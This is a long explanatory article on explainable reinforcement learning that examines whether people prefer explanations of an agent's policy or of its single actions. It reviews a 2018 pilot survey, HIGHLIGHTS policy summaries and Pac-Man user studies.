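# Do people prefer explanations of an agent's whole policy or of its next action?

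## Explaining one action and explaining a policy

Explainable reinforcement learning is artificial intelligence research that tries to make the behaviour of autonomous agents understandable to people. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions that change its surroundings, receives numerical rewards, and learns over many attempts which actions bring the largest total reward. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games, drive simulated cars and control traffic lights. Many of these agents run on neural networks that even specialists find hard to understand.

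An explanation can address an agent's next action or its policy, the rule that produces a long run of actions. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) reported a pilot survey in which people tended to favour explanations of the policy. How widely that result applies depends on what "explaining the policy" means, and researchers have used the phrase in several ways.

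### States, actions, rewards and policies

Van der Waa and colleagues illustrated their method with a grid world, a board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent starts at the bottom left and must reach a goal at the top right. A forest, some traps and a monster lie in between. The traps and the monster are in one region, and the monster starts moving towards the agent as soon as the agent enters that region. A run fails if the agent steps into a trap or lands next to the monster.

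A state is the information the agent uses to choose its next action. In the grid world, it consists of the agent's coordinates and whether a forest, a trap or the monster is in a neighbouring square. The actions are up, down, left and right, and each has a small chance of an unintended result. The reward is the number the agent receives after each action: a small penalty for any step, a slightly larger penalty for stepping into the forest, a large penalty for a trap or the monster, and a large positive reward for the goal.

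A policy assigns an action, or sometimes a probability for each action, to every state the agent may meet. A trajectory is the series of states and actions that results when the agent follows its policy from some starting point. One policy has many trajectories because the agent can start in different places and its moves sometimes go wrong.

To compare actions, many agents estimate a Q-value for each. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and follows its policy from then on. In symbols,

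Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where s is the state, a the action, and r₁, r₂, r₃ the rewards after each step. E stands for the average over everything that chance may bring, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes distant rewards count for less than near ones.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary step scores −1 point, a forest step −2, a trap or the monster −100, and the goal +100. The agent stands four rows below the goal and four columns to its left. Three forest squares lie directly above the agent, and the monster's region lies to its right. The way up through the forest takes eight moves: three forest steps (−6), four ordinary steps (−4) and a last move onto the goal (+100), for a total of 90 points. The way to the right also takes eight moves and earns 93 points if the agent reaches the goal. But suppose that in one run out of four the monster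 catches the agent on the fourth move, ending the run at −103. If we ignore discounting and stray moves, the Q-value of "right" is 0.75 × 93 − 0.25 × 103 = 44, against 90 for "up". The agent therefore goes up, although the next step scores lower in that direction.

### Scope, horizon and amount of information

An explanation's scope is how much of the agent's behaviour it covers, from one action to the whole policy. Its horizon is how far into the future the consequences it describes extend. Four explanations for the same square of the grid show that researchers can vary the two separately.

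| | Immediate effects | Distant effects |
|---|---|---|
| **One action** | The agent will move up. This takes it into the forest, which costs a small penalty. | The agent will move up. This lets it reach the goal in eight moves without meeting the monster. |
| **A path of four actions** | The agent will move up three times and then right. The first three moves each cost a small forest penalty; the fourth takes it back onto open ground. | The agent will move up three times and then right. This route lets it reach the goal four moves later without meeting the monster. |

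In this example, the agent chooses its action entirely for its distant effects. Explaining the action by its immediate effect is accurate but makes the agent look foolish, because the explanation mentions only a penalty. Extending the explanation to a path adds two more forest penalties and still doesn't give the reason. An explanation that includes later effects does give it, even if it covers only one move. This result follows from the square chosen for the example. Someone who had to walk beside the agent would want to know that it turns right after three moves, so an explanation that covers more moves would be useful to them.

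Some existing methods also explain a single action through its longer-term consequences. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) explains one action of a simulated car by showing the next seven steps beside the seven that would have followed the car's second-best action. Reward decomposition, which splits an action's Q-value into named parts such as speed and safety, also concerns one action, but its numbers include all the rewards the agent expects afterwards. A saliency map, an overlay showing which parts of the input most influenced a decision, doesn't show any later steps. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods can show which features influenced an action but leave unclear how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent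 expects to deal with the consequences.

Explanations also differ in how much information they give, and those with a wider scope tend to give more. In the table, the single-action explanations are 16 and 18 words long, while the path explanations are 28 and 24. But length doesn't have to increase with scope. "The agent will go round through the forest and reach the goal safely" covers a whole route in 13 words, and an explanation of the single move could fill a paragraph if it listed the neighbouring squares, the penalties and both Q-values.

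One common way to shorten an explanation is to make it contrastive. A contrastive explanation covers why an agent does one thing (the fact) rather than another (the foil), and it can leave out whatever the two have in common. In the user study in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), for example, the complete and contrastive explanations were both about the agent's whole policy but differed in length.

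The explanation in the bottom right of the table has a wider scope, a longer horizon and 50% more words than the one in the top left. If participants in an experiment prefer it, their choice alone doesn't show which of these differences they liked.

### Two meanings of "policy explanation"

The path in the table is only part of the policy. Van der Waa and colleagues simulate the agent's behavior to produce this kind of explanation. Starting from the current state, a model of the environment predicts the most probable result of the agent's next action, then of the action after that, for a set number of steps. A template turns the resulting trajectory into a sentence about what the agent will do and what will result.

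Much of the literature means something broader by explaining a policy. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents that balance several objectives, describes policy-level or "global" methods as explaining an agent's overall behavioural patterns, and "local" methods as explaining specific decisions. For the grid world, a global explanation might read: "The agent takes the shortest route unless the monster's region is in the way. Then it goes round the region, through the forest if necessary." A global explanation can also be a decision tree that reproduces the agent's choices, or a policy summary, which is a small set of selected states or clips that shows how the agent generally behaves.

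The difference between the two matters when something goes wrong. Suppose the agent tries to move up but slips right, into the monster's region. The path described in the explanation no longer applies, and the reader can't tell from it what happens now. The policy still assigns an action to the new state, and a good global explanation would give some idea of it. But a global explanation may leave a person unsure which way the agent will turn at a particular square, especially if there are two ways round.

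Saulières's survey treats policies, sequences of actions and single actions as separate targets of explanation, and classifies the 2018 method under sequences. Saulières counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain sequences. Saulières suspects that so few explain sequences because researchers kept the habits of an older field, the explanation of classifiers (programs that sort images or records into categories), where people explain either one decision or the whole model and there is no sequence of actions to explain.

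The counts make the two categories look more separate than they are. A reader can follow one branch of a decision tree to get an explanation of one action, and Saulières counts such trees as policy explanations only because their main product is a readable policy. Still, if people prefer to hear about an agent's next several actions, that isn't evidence that they prefer a description of how it behaves in all situations.

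### What studies measure

Some measures record opinions. In a forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the one they find more helpful. This ranks the explanations clearly but doesn't show how much better the preferred one is or whether either is good. Satisfaction ratings provide some of that information. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system, and proposes a questionnaire on whether an explanation is understandable, sufficiently detailed, complete and useful for the user's goals, among other things. In a trial of the questionnaire, eight volunteers gave deliberately good explanations an average of 42.75 points and deliberately bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but only marginally significant because the group was so small.

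Other measures test what people know about the agent. In action prediction, people say what the agent will do next. Mental-model tests assess a person's broader idea of how the agent works, for instance by having participants rank the agent's priorities. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version in which researchers train several agents on different rewards and participants pick a particular agent's goal from a list. They place the sub-goal, which is what the agent is trying to achieve over its next few moves, between the next action and the final goal. Sub-goals suit long tasks well, but there is no agreed way to establish an agent's "true" sub-goal.

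Each of these tests can favour one scope of explanation over the other. Knowing why the agent went up at one square helps a person answer a question about a similar square, while having seen the agent in many situations helps with a question about its priorities. Gyevnar and Towers note that next-action prediction is easy to score, but that the action may be easy to guess and reveals little about agents that need hundreds of actions to reach a goal. Next-action prediction also doesn't work when the explanation gives the answer away. The path explanations in the table contain the next four moves, so a participant could predict those moves by reading them back. A fair test would have to use a state that the explanation did not cover.

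Researchers need to measure trust in two ways. Stated trust is what people report when asked whether they trust the agent or would rely on it. Appropriate trust is trust that matches how well the agent performs, and measuring it requires cases where the agent is right and cases where it is wrong. According to *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), an explanation should raise trust only where the increase is justified. If the grid-world agent walked into the monster's region and failed in one run out of four, an explanation that persuaded everyone to rely on it there would score well on stated trust and badly on appropriate trust.

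Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgements of whether the fat content exceeded some percentage. The AI was right three times out of four. One type of explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four similar plates. When participants only had to predict the AI's answer, they preferred and trusted the similar plates. When they had to judge the meals themselves with the AI's help, they preferred and trusted the lists of ingredients, but caught the AI's errors better with the similar plates. The experiment did not compare explanations of a policy with explanations of an action, because the AI made isolated judgements and had no policy over time. But it shows that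 a preference can reverse with the task, and that people may prefer the explanation that helps them less.

One likely reason, as Buçinca and colleagues argue, is that a prediction task forces people to attend to the explanation, whereas people making their own decision can skim it. Different tests of knowledge can also give conflicting results. Hoffman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who drew more adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend collecting both opinions and behaviour and checking whether they correlate. Of the 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning in Saulières's survey, 55 included a user study, so much of the field has collected neither kind of data.

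### Three views

Some researchers favour explaining the policy because an agent's behaviour takes shape over long runs of decisions. Admoni (2026) argues in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that local or fragmentary explanations leave users to infer the strategy from partial evidence. Researchers who favour explaining the single decision reply that people often have to accept, correct or contest one particular choice, and that they can use a short account of that choice. A third group also explains the single action, but by where it leads, arguing that the reason for a move such as the step into the forest usually lies several moves ahead.

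## The 2018 pilot study that found a preference for policy explanations

The claim that people prefer explanations of an agent's policy comes from a short paper by Van der Waa and colleagues at the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research. The paper was mainly about a new method for generating answers to questions about an agent's behaviour, but they also ran an online survey to find out which kinds of answer people liked. The method matters to the result because it determined what "an explanation of the policy" meant in the survey.

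Van der Waa and colleagues wanted to improve on a method that Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah published in 2017. That method records which facts tend to be true when an agent takes a particular action, so it can answer a question such as "When do you turn left?" Van der Waa and colleagues objected that the list of facts and actions grows too long to follow in large problems, and that it shows what the agent does but not why. They chose to explain the agent's behaviour by its consequences, because they believed that people without training in reinforcement learning mostly want to know what the agent predicts will happen and whether it rates the result as good or bad. The survey didn't test this belief, since all the explanations in it were about consequences.

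### Translating states and actions

An agent in the grid world works with coordinates and numerical rewards, which mean little to an onlooker, so the method adds two translations. The first turns each state into yes-or-no descriptions, such as whether the agent is in the forest or next to a wall, a trap or the monster. The second estimates how likely an action is to lead to each of several outcomes, such as reaching the goal or landing in a trap. Designers can mark each outcome as good or bad, so that the explanation presents good and bad outcomes differently.

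Classifiers produce the translations, and researchers can train them while the agent is still exploring. The agent learns from the original states and rewards, so the translations don't change its behaviour. An explanation can mention a concept, such as a dead end, only if researchers have trained a classifier to recognise it.

### Turning a "why not" question into a foil policy

In the paper's example, a user asks why the agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The route the agent takes is the fact, and the route the user suggests is the foil. A good answer compares what happens on each, but the user has given only a rough instruction for the foil. The method turns this instruction into a complete policy by adding a bonus to the agent's own Q-values:

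Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a).

Q_t is the Q-value the agent has learned, and Q_I is the bonus for actions the user asked about. Q_f is their sum, and the agent chooses actions by applying its usual selection rule to Q_f. In the example, "right" earns a bonus until the agent has a wall on its right, and from then on "up" earns one. Each bonus has to be large enough to raise the suggested action's total above that of the action the agent would otherwise have chosen.

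The researchers gave the agent a bonus for making the user's moves rather than forcing it to make them, because a bonus leaves it free to take another action if that action still scores higher in the long run. The simulation then shows how the agent would behave if it favoured the user's suggestion. However, the simulated route may differ somewhat from the one the user asked about.

### How the weight sets the scope

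The bonus shrinks as the agent gets further from its present state. The method multiplies it by a weight,

w = exp(−(d/σ)²),

where d is the distance from the present state and σ is a number the researchers choose. A small σ confines the bonus to the immediate surroundings, while a large one extends it over more states.

The subtraction in the formula for the bonus looks reversed. Van der Waa and colleagues multiply the weight by R(s, a_f) − R(s, a_t), the reward for the foil action minus the reward for the learned action, and then by 1 + ε, where ε is a positive number that controls how strongly the foil action is favored. If the learned action earns −1 and the foil action −2, the difference is −1, which lowers the foil action's score when the bonus is meant to raise it. Swapping the terms makes the difference +1, which closes the gap, and the factor 1 + ε then puts the foil action ahead.

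Swapping the terms isn't enough when the agent has chosen an action for its distant effects. Take again the agent that stands below three forest squares, with a Q-value of 90 for "up" and 44 for "right". On the next step "right" already earns more than "up" (−1 against −2), yet it needs over 46 extra points to overtake it. A bonus that reliably does the job has to use the difference in Q-values:

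bonus = w × [Q_t(s, a_t) − Q_t(s, a_f)] × (1 + ε).

Suppose ε is 1. On the agent's present square w is also 1, so "right" gets a bonus of 46 × 2 = 92 and rises to 136, above 90. The gap in Q-values will differ on other squares, but the foil action will have the higher value wherever w × (1 + ε) is greater than 1, which here means wherever w is above 0.5. The table shows the results if each foil move takes the agent one square further away and the agent considers only the bonus for its next move.

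| Distance from the present square | Weight if σ = 1 | Action taken | Weight if σ = 3 | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | foil | 1 | foil |
| 1 | 0.37 | learned | 0.89 | foil |
| 2 | 0.02 | learned | 0.64 | foil |
| 3 | 0.0001 | learned | 0.37 | learned |

With σ at 1, the foil policy differs from the learned policy for one move, so the explanation is about a single action. With σ at 3, it differs for three moves, and the explanation is about a short path. A researcher using this method can therefore set the scope of an explanation anywhere from one action to a long run of them. The number of foil moves also depends on ε. If ε were 0.1, even σ = 3 would produce only one foil move, because 0.89 × 1.1 is 0.98.

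The bonuses also have their own discount factor. With a value near 1, the foil policy may take a detour that gives it more chances to perform the suggested action later. With a value of 0, it is supposed to perform the suggested action at once whenever the agent is near its starting state. The printed formula can't produce this behaviour, because it multiplies the bonus by the ratio of this discount factor to the agent's own, and a ratio of 0 removes the bonus.

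These errors may not have affected the survey. Van der Waa and colleagues write that their method can generate both single-action and policy explanations by changing the weighting or the discount factor, but they don't say whether they used it to produce the examples that participants read or wrote them by hand. They left tests of the method on complex benchmarks for future work.

### Comparing the two paths

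The method then simulates the foil policy and the learned policy for n steps from the present state. The researchers recommend that n be at least 3σ, because the weight there is about 0.0001 and the foil policy is practically the same as the learned one. That is at least three steps when σ is 1 and at least nine when σ is 3. Unless researchers hold n constant, an explanation with a wider scope will also have a longer horizon, and there will usually be more consequences to report.

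If the user hasn't suggested a foil, the explanation describes the learned path. One template gives the action the agent will take most often, the situations it will meet, and the good and bad outcomes. Another gives two actions and the situations in which the agent will take each. The second reads more like a general rule, but it covers only situations on the simulated path.

For a contrastive explanation, the method takes the consequences of one path (the fact) and removes any that also occur on the other (the foil), so the result depends heavily on which path is the fact. Suppose the learned route leads through the forest to the goal, while the alternative usually ends next to the monster. The explanation includes the forest and the goal if the learned route is the fact, but only the monster if it is the foil. An explanation can also include all three by combining the unique consequences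 of both routes.

In the survey, the researchers removed consequences in one direction only, and they systematically varied whether the learned behaviour was the fact or the foil. Some contrastive explanations would therefore have described what the agent's choice brings about, and others what it avoids. If an agent moves to escape danger, an explanation must mention the danger to give the reason for the move. This difference could easily have affected which explanations people found helpful, but the paper gives no results for it.

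The simulation can also omit the reason for the agent's choice. The version that van der Waa and colleagues develop in detail follows only the most probable result of each action. If the monster catches the agent in only one run out of four, the simulated path to the right reaches the goal safely. Both paths then end at the goal, and the only outcome unique to the learned route is the forest. The explanation would include the one disadvantage of going up but omit the risk of going right, which made going up worthwhile. The researchers note that one could instead build a Markov chain, which represents every possible path and its probability. That would preserve the risk, but their templates are written for a single path.

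### The survey

The 82 participants read pairs of explanations about the grid world and selected the one in each pair that helped them most to understand the agent's behaviour. Some explanations covered the agent's next action and others covered its policy. Some contrasted the agent's choice with its second-best action or policy, while others gave all the consequences.

Afterwards, the researchers asked which of four properties the participants had used in choosing:

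- length (long or short)
- amount of information (ample or little)
- scope (actions or strategies)
- horizon (short-term or distant consequences)

The published finding comes from this follow-up question. Van der Waa and colleagues report that participants preferred explanations that address strategy and policy and provide ample information. They plot the percentage of participants for each property in a chart but don't state the percentages in the text. The text also includes no statistical test, description of the participants, or count of how often they chose a policy explanation over a single-action one.

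A sample of 82 people is enough to detect a strong preference but not a slight one. If half the participants named a property, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 11 percentage points, even if they were a random sample of the population being studied. The text doesn't give the percentages, so a reader can't judge whether the preference for policy explanations was large enough to be reliable.

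The study's abstract and conclusion both report the preference for policy explanations but leave out the preference for ample information. The conclusion also drops the abstract's cautious "tend to" and states that users "prefer" explanations about policies.

### How much the survey can show

People's stated reasons are weaker evidence than their choices. A participant who chose the policy explanation in six pairs out of ten and one who chose it in all ten could both name strategy as a reason, and they would count equally in the chart. A large majority could therefore name strategy even if participants chose policy explanations only slightly more than half the time. People may also be mistaken about what influenced them, particularly when they pick their reasons from a list afterwards. The four properties on the list didn't include contrast or the swapping of fact and foil, although the explanations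 differed in both.

Scope may also have varied together with the other properties. If the policy explanations were longer, fuller and more far-sighted, people who simply wanted more detail would have chosen them, and could have given strategy, information or both as their reason. This is plausible because the study also found that people liked ample information. To rule it out, the researchers would have needed pairs that differed only in scope, such as an explanation of one action and an explanation of a path that were equally long and named the same number of equally distant consequences. They don't say whether the survey included any such pairs. Using contrast to shorten an explanation can also change how well it works, since *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* found that complete explanations generally worked better than contrastive ones of the same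 size.

Van der Waa and colleagues point out a different problem. The best next action in the grid world was usually obvious, so participants may have found an explanation of it trivial. An explanation of the path told them about later moves that they might not have worked out. The survey may therefore show only that people prefer explanations that tell them something new. If a self-driving car suddenly brakes on an empty road, however, the passenger is puzzled by that single action. The grid world offered few such moments, so the survey doesn't show what participants would have preferred in one.

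The participants judged which explanation helped them understand, but the survey didn't test their understanding by having them predict the agent's next move or say what it would do from another square. People's preferences can differ greatly from how well they understand. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found no significant preference between two kinds of explanation, even though one led to far more accurate predictions. The 2018 survey didn't measure trust either.

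The researchers planned a larger study of how well their explanations teach people about the agent and how they affect trust. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Explainable artificial intelligence for human AI collaboration* (2022), developed and evaluated a core set of explanations that an agent can give the people it works with. It is unclear from the abstract whether the evaluation included the planned study, and the abstract doesn't mention a preference for policies over actions.

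Finally, the method's policy explanations cover only the path the agent is expected to take from its current state, so participants who chose one weren't choosing a description of how the agent behaves across the whole board. The follow-up question, as the researchers describe it, used "strategies" to mean policies. Participants who cited strategy as a reason may have liked learning the agent's plan for reaching the goal, but an explanation of one action can also include that plan if it describes the action's distant consequences.

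In one simple task, participants said that they liked explanations about an agent's strategy and explanations with plenty of information. The researchers presented the survey as a pilot, and its narrow result is a good reason to run a better experiment, but not a sound basis for deciding how agents in general should explain themselves.

### How later papers used the finding

Other researchers left out some of these limits when they cited the survey. In *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) write that the study "showed" that users tend to favour explanations about policy. They don't give the number of participants or mention that the next action was obvious. They also write that van der Waa's team proposed the method because of this preference. In the 2018 paper, the method comes first, and the survey asks people about the sorts of explanation it can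 produce. A reader of the 2022 paper could easily conclude that the method was designed around an established fact about users.

Krajna and colleagues criticize the method more than the finding. They object that it generates an explanation only when a person thinks the agent should have done something else. This is true of its contrastive explanations, but the method can also describe the learned path without anyone proposing an alternative. Their stronger objections are that someone has to model how actions change the situation for each new problem, and that no program can explore all the possible transitions in a complex, unbounded environment. Because the explanations are based on simulated consequences, their accuracy depends on the accuracy of that model.

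Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, list the 2018 method as both global and local. The 2018 survey didn't show participants descriptions of an agent's overall behaviour, so a reader who takes "global" to describe what they saw will wrongly think the result supports such descriptions.

No one appears to have published a direct replication, meaning a new survey with the same kinds of explanation and the same questions. A faithful one would be hard to run from the paper alone, because the text omits the examples that participants read and the number of pairs.

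Recent studies have examined related questions but haven't repeated the pilot's comparison. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) covers both summaries of a policy and answers to users' specific questions, but the researchers tested the two in separate studies. In the study of summaries, participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with a new kind of summary and 3.1 with a simpler one. This shows that the design of a policy explanation matters, but not whether people prefer an explanation of a policy or of one action.

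*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, gives another reason to replicate the pilot in more than one task. Participants preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full explanations in two others. That comparison wasn't about scope, but if a preference between explanations can reverse between scenarios, a survey that used a single grid world could have had a different result with another example.

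## The case for explaining the whole policy

People often have to decide whether to rely on an agent before they know which situations it will meet. An explanation of one decision covers one state, and the agent may behave quite differently in the next. Researchers who favour explaining the policy therefore want to show how an agent behaves across many states. The 2018 pilot didn't test policy explanations in this global sense.

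*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car. A driver who can anticipate what the car will do in different scenarios is better prepared to take control where it might perform badly. The same knowledge would help someone choose between two agents, decide how much freedom to give one, or reassess one after its developers update its policy. *HIGHLIGHTS* aims to describe "which actions will be taken by the agent in different states" rather than to explain a single action. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) objects that explanations of an agent's individual decisions "do not provide any information about its behavior in different contexts".

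That objection is a little too strong, since the reason for one action helps people predict what the agent will do in similar states. But someone who learns that the grid-world agent entered the forest to avoid the monster can't tell whether it would still enter if the detour were three times as long, or what it would do if a trap blocked the forest. They would need to see more of its decisions, and someone would have to choose which ones.

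Showing everything the agent does isn't practical. Amir and Amir point out that a full recording of a self-driving car might include an hour in a traffic jam, and viewers may stop paying attention before anything important happens. They base their summaries on the highlights videos that sports scouts use to assess players, except that a summary of an agent should also include its failures.

### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses the clips

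HIGHLIGHTS is an algorithm that picks a few short clips from many simulated runs. It works as follows, with the settings from the 2018 experiments in brackets:

1. Run the agent in simulation, letting it follow its policy (50 runs).
2. Give each state an importance score, which is the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values there: I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).
3. Keep the k states with the highest scores (k = 5). Once the summary is full, a new state enters only if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring state, which then drops out.
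4. Save each chosen state as part of a clip, so that viewers can see what led up to it and what followed (40 consecutive states, ten of them after the chosen one).
5. After choosing a state, skip the next few so that clips don't overlap (50 states).

The score is high in states where a wrong move would make the outcome much worse. On a motorway, missing an exit can cause a long delay, so the state just before the exit scores high. In a city where the next turning is just as good, the state just before a turning scores low.

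Huber and colleagues later changed the score to the gap between the best and second-best Q-values. The table compares the two scores in four invented states with three actions each.

| Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, −20 | 30 | 1 |
| 10, 9, 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 10, −19, −20 | 30 | 29 |
| 10, 10, −20 | 30 | 0 |

The original score differs between the first state, where one action is disastrous, and the second, where all three are fine. The later score is 1 in both and is high only in the third state, where the agent has a single good option.

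Huber and colleagues made the change because their version of Pac-Man had nine actions instead of four, and some of them overlapped. For example, "left" and "up-left" often have the same effect. Two of their three agents were clearly biased against certain actions, so the lowest Q-value could be an arbitrary number for a move the agent had hardly tried. But overlapping actions can also distort the new score. In the last row of the table, the first two actions might be "left" and "up-left". The state scores 0, even though the third action leads to disaster, because the first two are effectively the same safe move.

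Scoring each state separately can fill a summary with near-identical scenes. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a second version of the algorithm, therefore compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary. Suppose a summary has room for two clips and contains a narrow escape from a ghost (score 30) and a move towards a power pellet (score 12). A second, very similar escape scores 25. The basic algorithm would replace the pellet clip with it because 25 is more than 12. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new escape with the old one and keeps the pellet clip because 25 is less than 30.

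Both versions show what the agent does but not why. A clip of the grid-world agent entering the forest would puzzle a viewer who didn't know about the monster.

### Choosing between Pac-Man agents

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on agents that played Ms. Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase her. Eating a power pellet lets the player eat the ghosts for a short time. The researchers trained three agents, for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. They averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents, without seeing the scores, and chose which one they would like to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents each time they picked the better agent.

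In the first experiment, 40 people used three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, clips from random moments, and clips from the start of play. The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12.09 times as high as with clips from the start. For example, if people were right 60% of the time with random clips, odds 2.38 times as high would mean being right about 78% of the time. However, the advantage over random clips was significant only when participants compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games.

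Clips from the start of play were especially misleading when participants compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest choice. Participants often described the best agent's play as risky, so Amir and Amir suspect that it took more risks early on. This supports their worry about judging an agent from a few moments that weren't carefully selected.

The second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Participants did better with either version of HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips (odds ratios of 3.06 for the basic version and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV). The diverse summaries beat the basic ones only for the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games, where the odds ratio was 4.2. This may be partly because the diverse summary of the weakest agent showed a ghost catching it, which participants often mentioned.

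Participants also rated which of two summaries of the same agent was more helpful, on a scale where 4 was neutral and 7 strongly favoured HIGHLIGHTS. In the first experiment, the median was 6 against clips from the start and 5 against random clips, but the preference was significant only for the best agent. One possible reason is that this agent had more skills to show. Another is that HIGHLIGHTS selects moments using the agent's own Q-values, which are less accurate in poorly trained agents. Relying on those values is a serious weakness if someone uses a summary to decide whether to rely on an agent. An agent that hasn't learned that ghosts are dangerous may give every move near a ghost a similar value, and the algorithm will then leave those moments out.

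*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) offers a way round this by letting users ask about an agent's behaviour and showing them clips in response. The paper still treats the clips as a global explanation, but a user worried about ghosts can look for them.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may feel they have seen enough because they don't know what it left out.

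Choosing between agents means deciding which one to rely on, so the task suits the argument for policy explanations. But participants didn't have to predict what an agent would do in a new state, the ability the argument emphasises. Huber and colleagues cite studies that did test prediction, in which summaries worked better when the method for selecting clips matched how people generalise from examples, and people seemed to generalise differently in different contexts. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) continues this line of work by treating the choice of demonstrations as a problem of statistical inference.

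### Adding saliency maps to the clips

Huber and colleagues combined summaries with explanations of individual decisions. They trained three neural-network Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One received the game's standard rewards, one received a reward only for eating power pellets, and the third received the standard rewards plus a penalty of 100 when a ghost caught it.

The researchers assigned 133 people to four groups. Two groups saw clips of states that the agent was likely to meet, and the other two saw clips that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had selected. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps, which appeared as green highlighting on the screen. Every summary contained five clips.

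Participants first described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to it. They gained points for objects connected with the agent's goal or the information it used, and lost points for wrong ones. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose the better player in each.

| Measure | Saliency maps | Likely states | Selected states | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
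| Score for identifying objects | no | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0.34 |
| | yes | 0.73 | 2.55 | 0.58 |
| Satisfaction when analysing strategy (1–5) | no | 3.17 | 3.63 | 0.29 |
| | yes | 3.12 | 3.52 | 0.27 |
| Correct choices of the better agent | no | 54% | 70% | 0.30 |
| | yes | 65% | 71% | 0.13 |

The effect size is a rank-biserial correlation. A value of 0.34 means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the person who saw selected states would be 34 percentage points more likely to score higher than to score lower. All the differences in the table were significant except the last, but the tests were one-sided, so they checked only for an improvement. A two-sided test would raise the p-value for satisfaction in the groups with saliency maps from 0.035 to about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Satisfaction with the summaries for choosing the better agent did not differ significantly.

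The saliency maps didn't significantly improve any of the main results. They may have helped people who saw likely states to choose the better agent (65% with maps, 54% without, p = 0.062), and people who saw selected states to describe strategies in their own words (an average score of 2.13 with maps, 1.50 without, p = 0.088). But among people who saw likely states, those with maps scored much lower at identifying objects than those without. The test for an improvement gave p = 0.965, so a test for a decline would give about 0.035. Nobody had predicted a decline, and it could be chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that more explanation is always better.

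People who saw selected states more often identified an agent's goal, such as eating power pellets, while those who saw saliency maps more often noticed that the agent relied mainly on the area around Pac-Man. Huber and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other, but fewer than a third of the reasons participants gave for their answers about strategy mentioned the saliency maps' green highlighting. Some participants found the highlighting hard to follow in a moving video, and others didn't know how to interpret it. In pilot studies, some people took widely scattered highlighting as a sign of a good agent that considered more information, when the agent hadn't yet learned what mattered.

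The experiment was also a weak test of single-action explanations in general. Huber and colleagues found that their saliency maps barely distinguished between actions, so a map could show that the agent relied on the area around Pac-Man but not why it went left instead of right. Other ways of explaining one decision might have helped more, including reward decomposition, which researchers have also combined with policy summaries.

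### What the studies compared

Neither study compared a policy summary with an explanation of a single decision. Participants who saw random or likely states also watched clips of the agent in several situations, so they too saw a summary of its policy, though a less carefully selected one. The results therefore show that the choice of states matters, but not that people prefer policy explanations to single-action explanations or learn more from them.

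Huber and colleagues left out a group that saw only local explanations because researchers must choose a state before they can explain a decision, and they think this choice already conveys something about the policy. This makes the comparison difficult, but researchers could still make it by using the same five states for everyone. One group would see clips of what the agent did, and the other would see still images with the reason for each action. Both groups would then answer questions about states that neither had seen.

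The choice of states matters for single-action explanations too. The groups with saliency maps saw the same kind of local explanation, but their average score for identifying objects was 2.55 with selected states and 0.73 with likely ones. Anyone who explains single decisions to teach people about an agent in general also needs a good way to select those decisions. The problem is smaller when a person asks about a decision the agent has just made, because the person has already picked the state.

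### Newer tests of policy summaries

Most recent studies have again compared one policy summary with another. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to turn text records of 50 runs into a written description of an agent's strategy. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid. After watching two minutes of an agent's behaviour, participants judged the written summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video. Of the 192 people in the analysis, 75.5% thought the written summary was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

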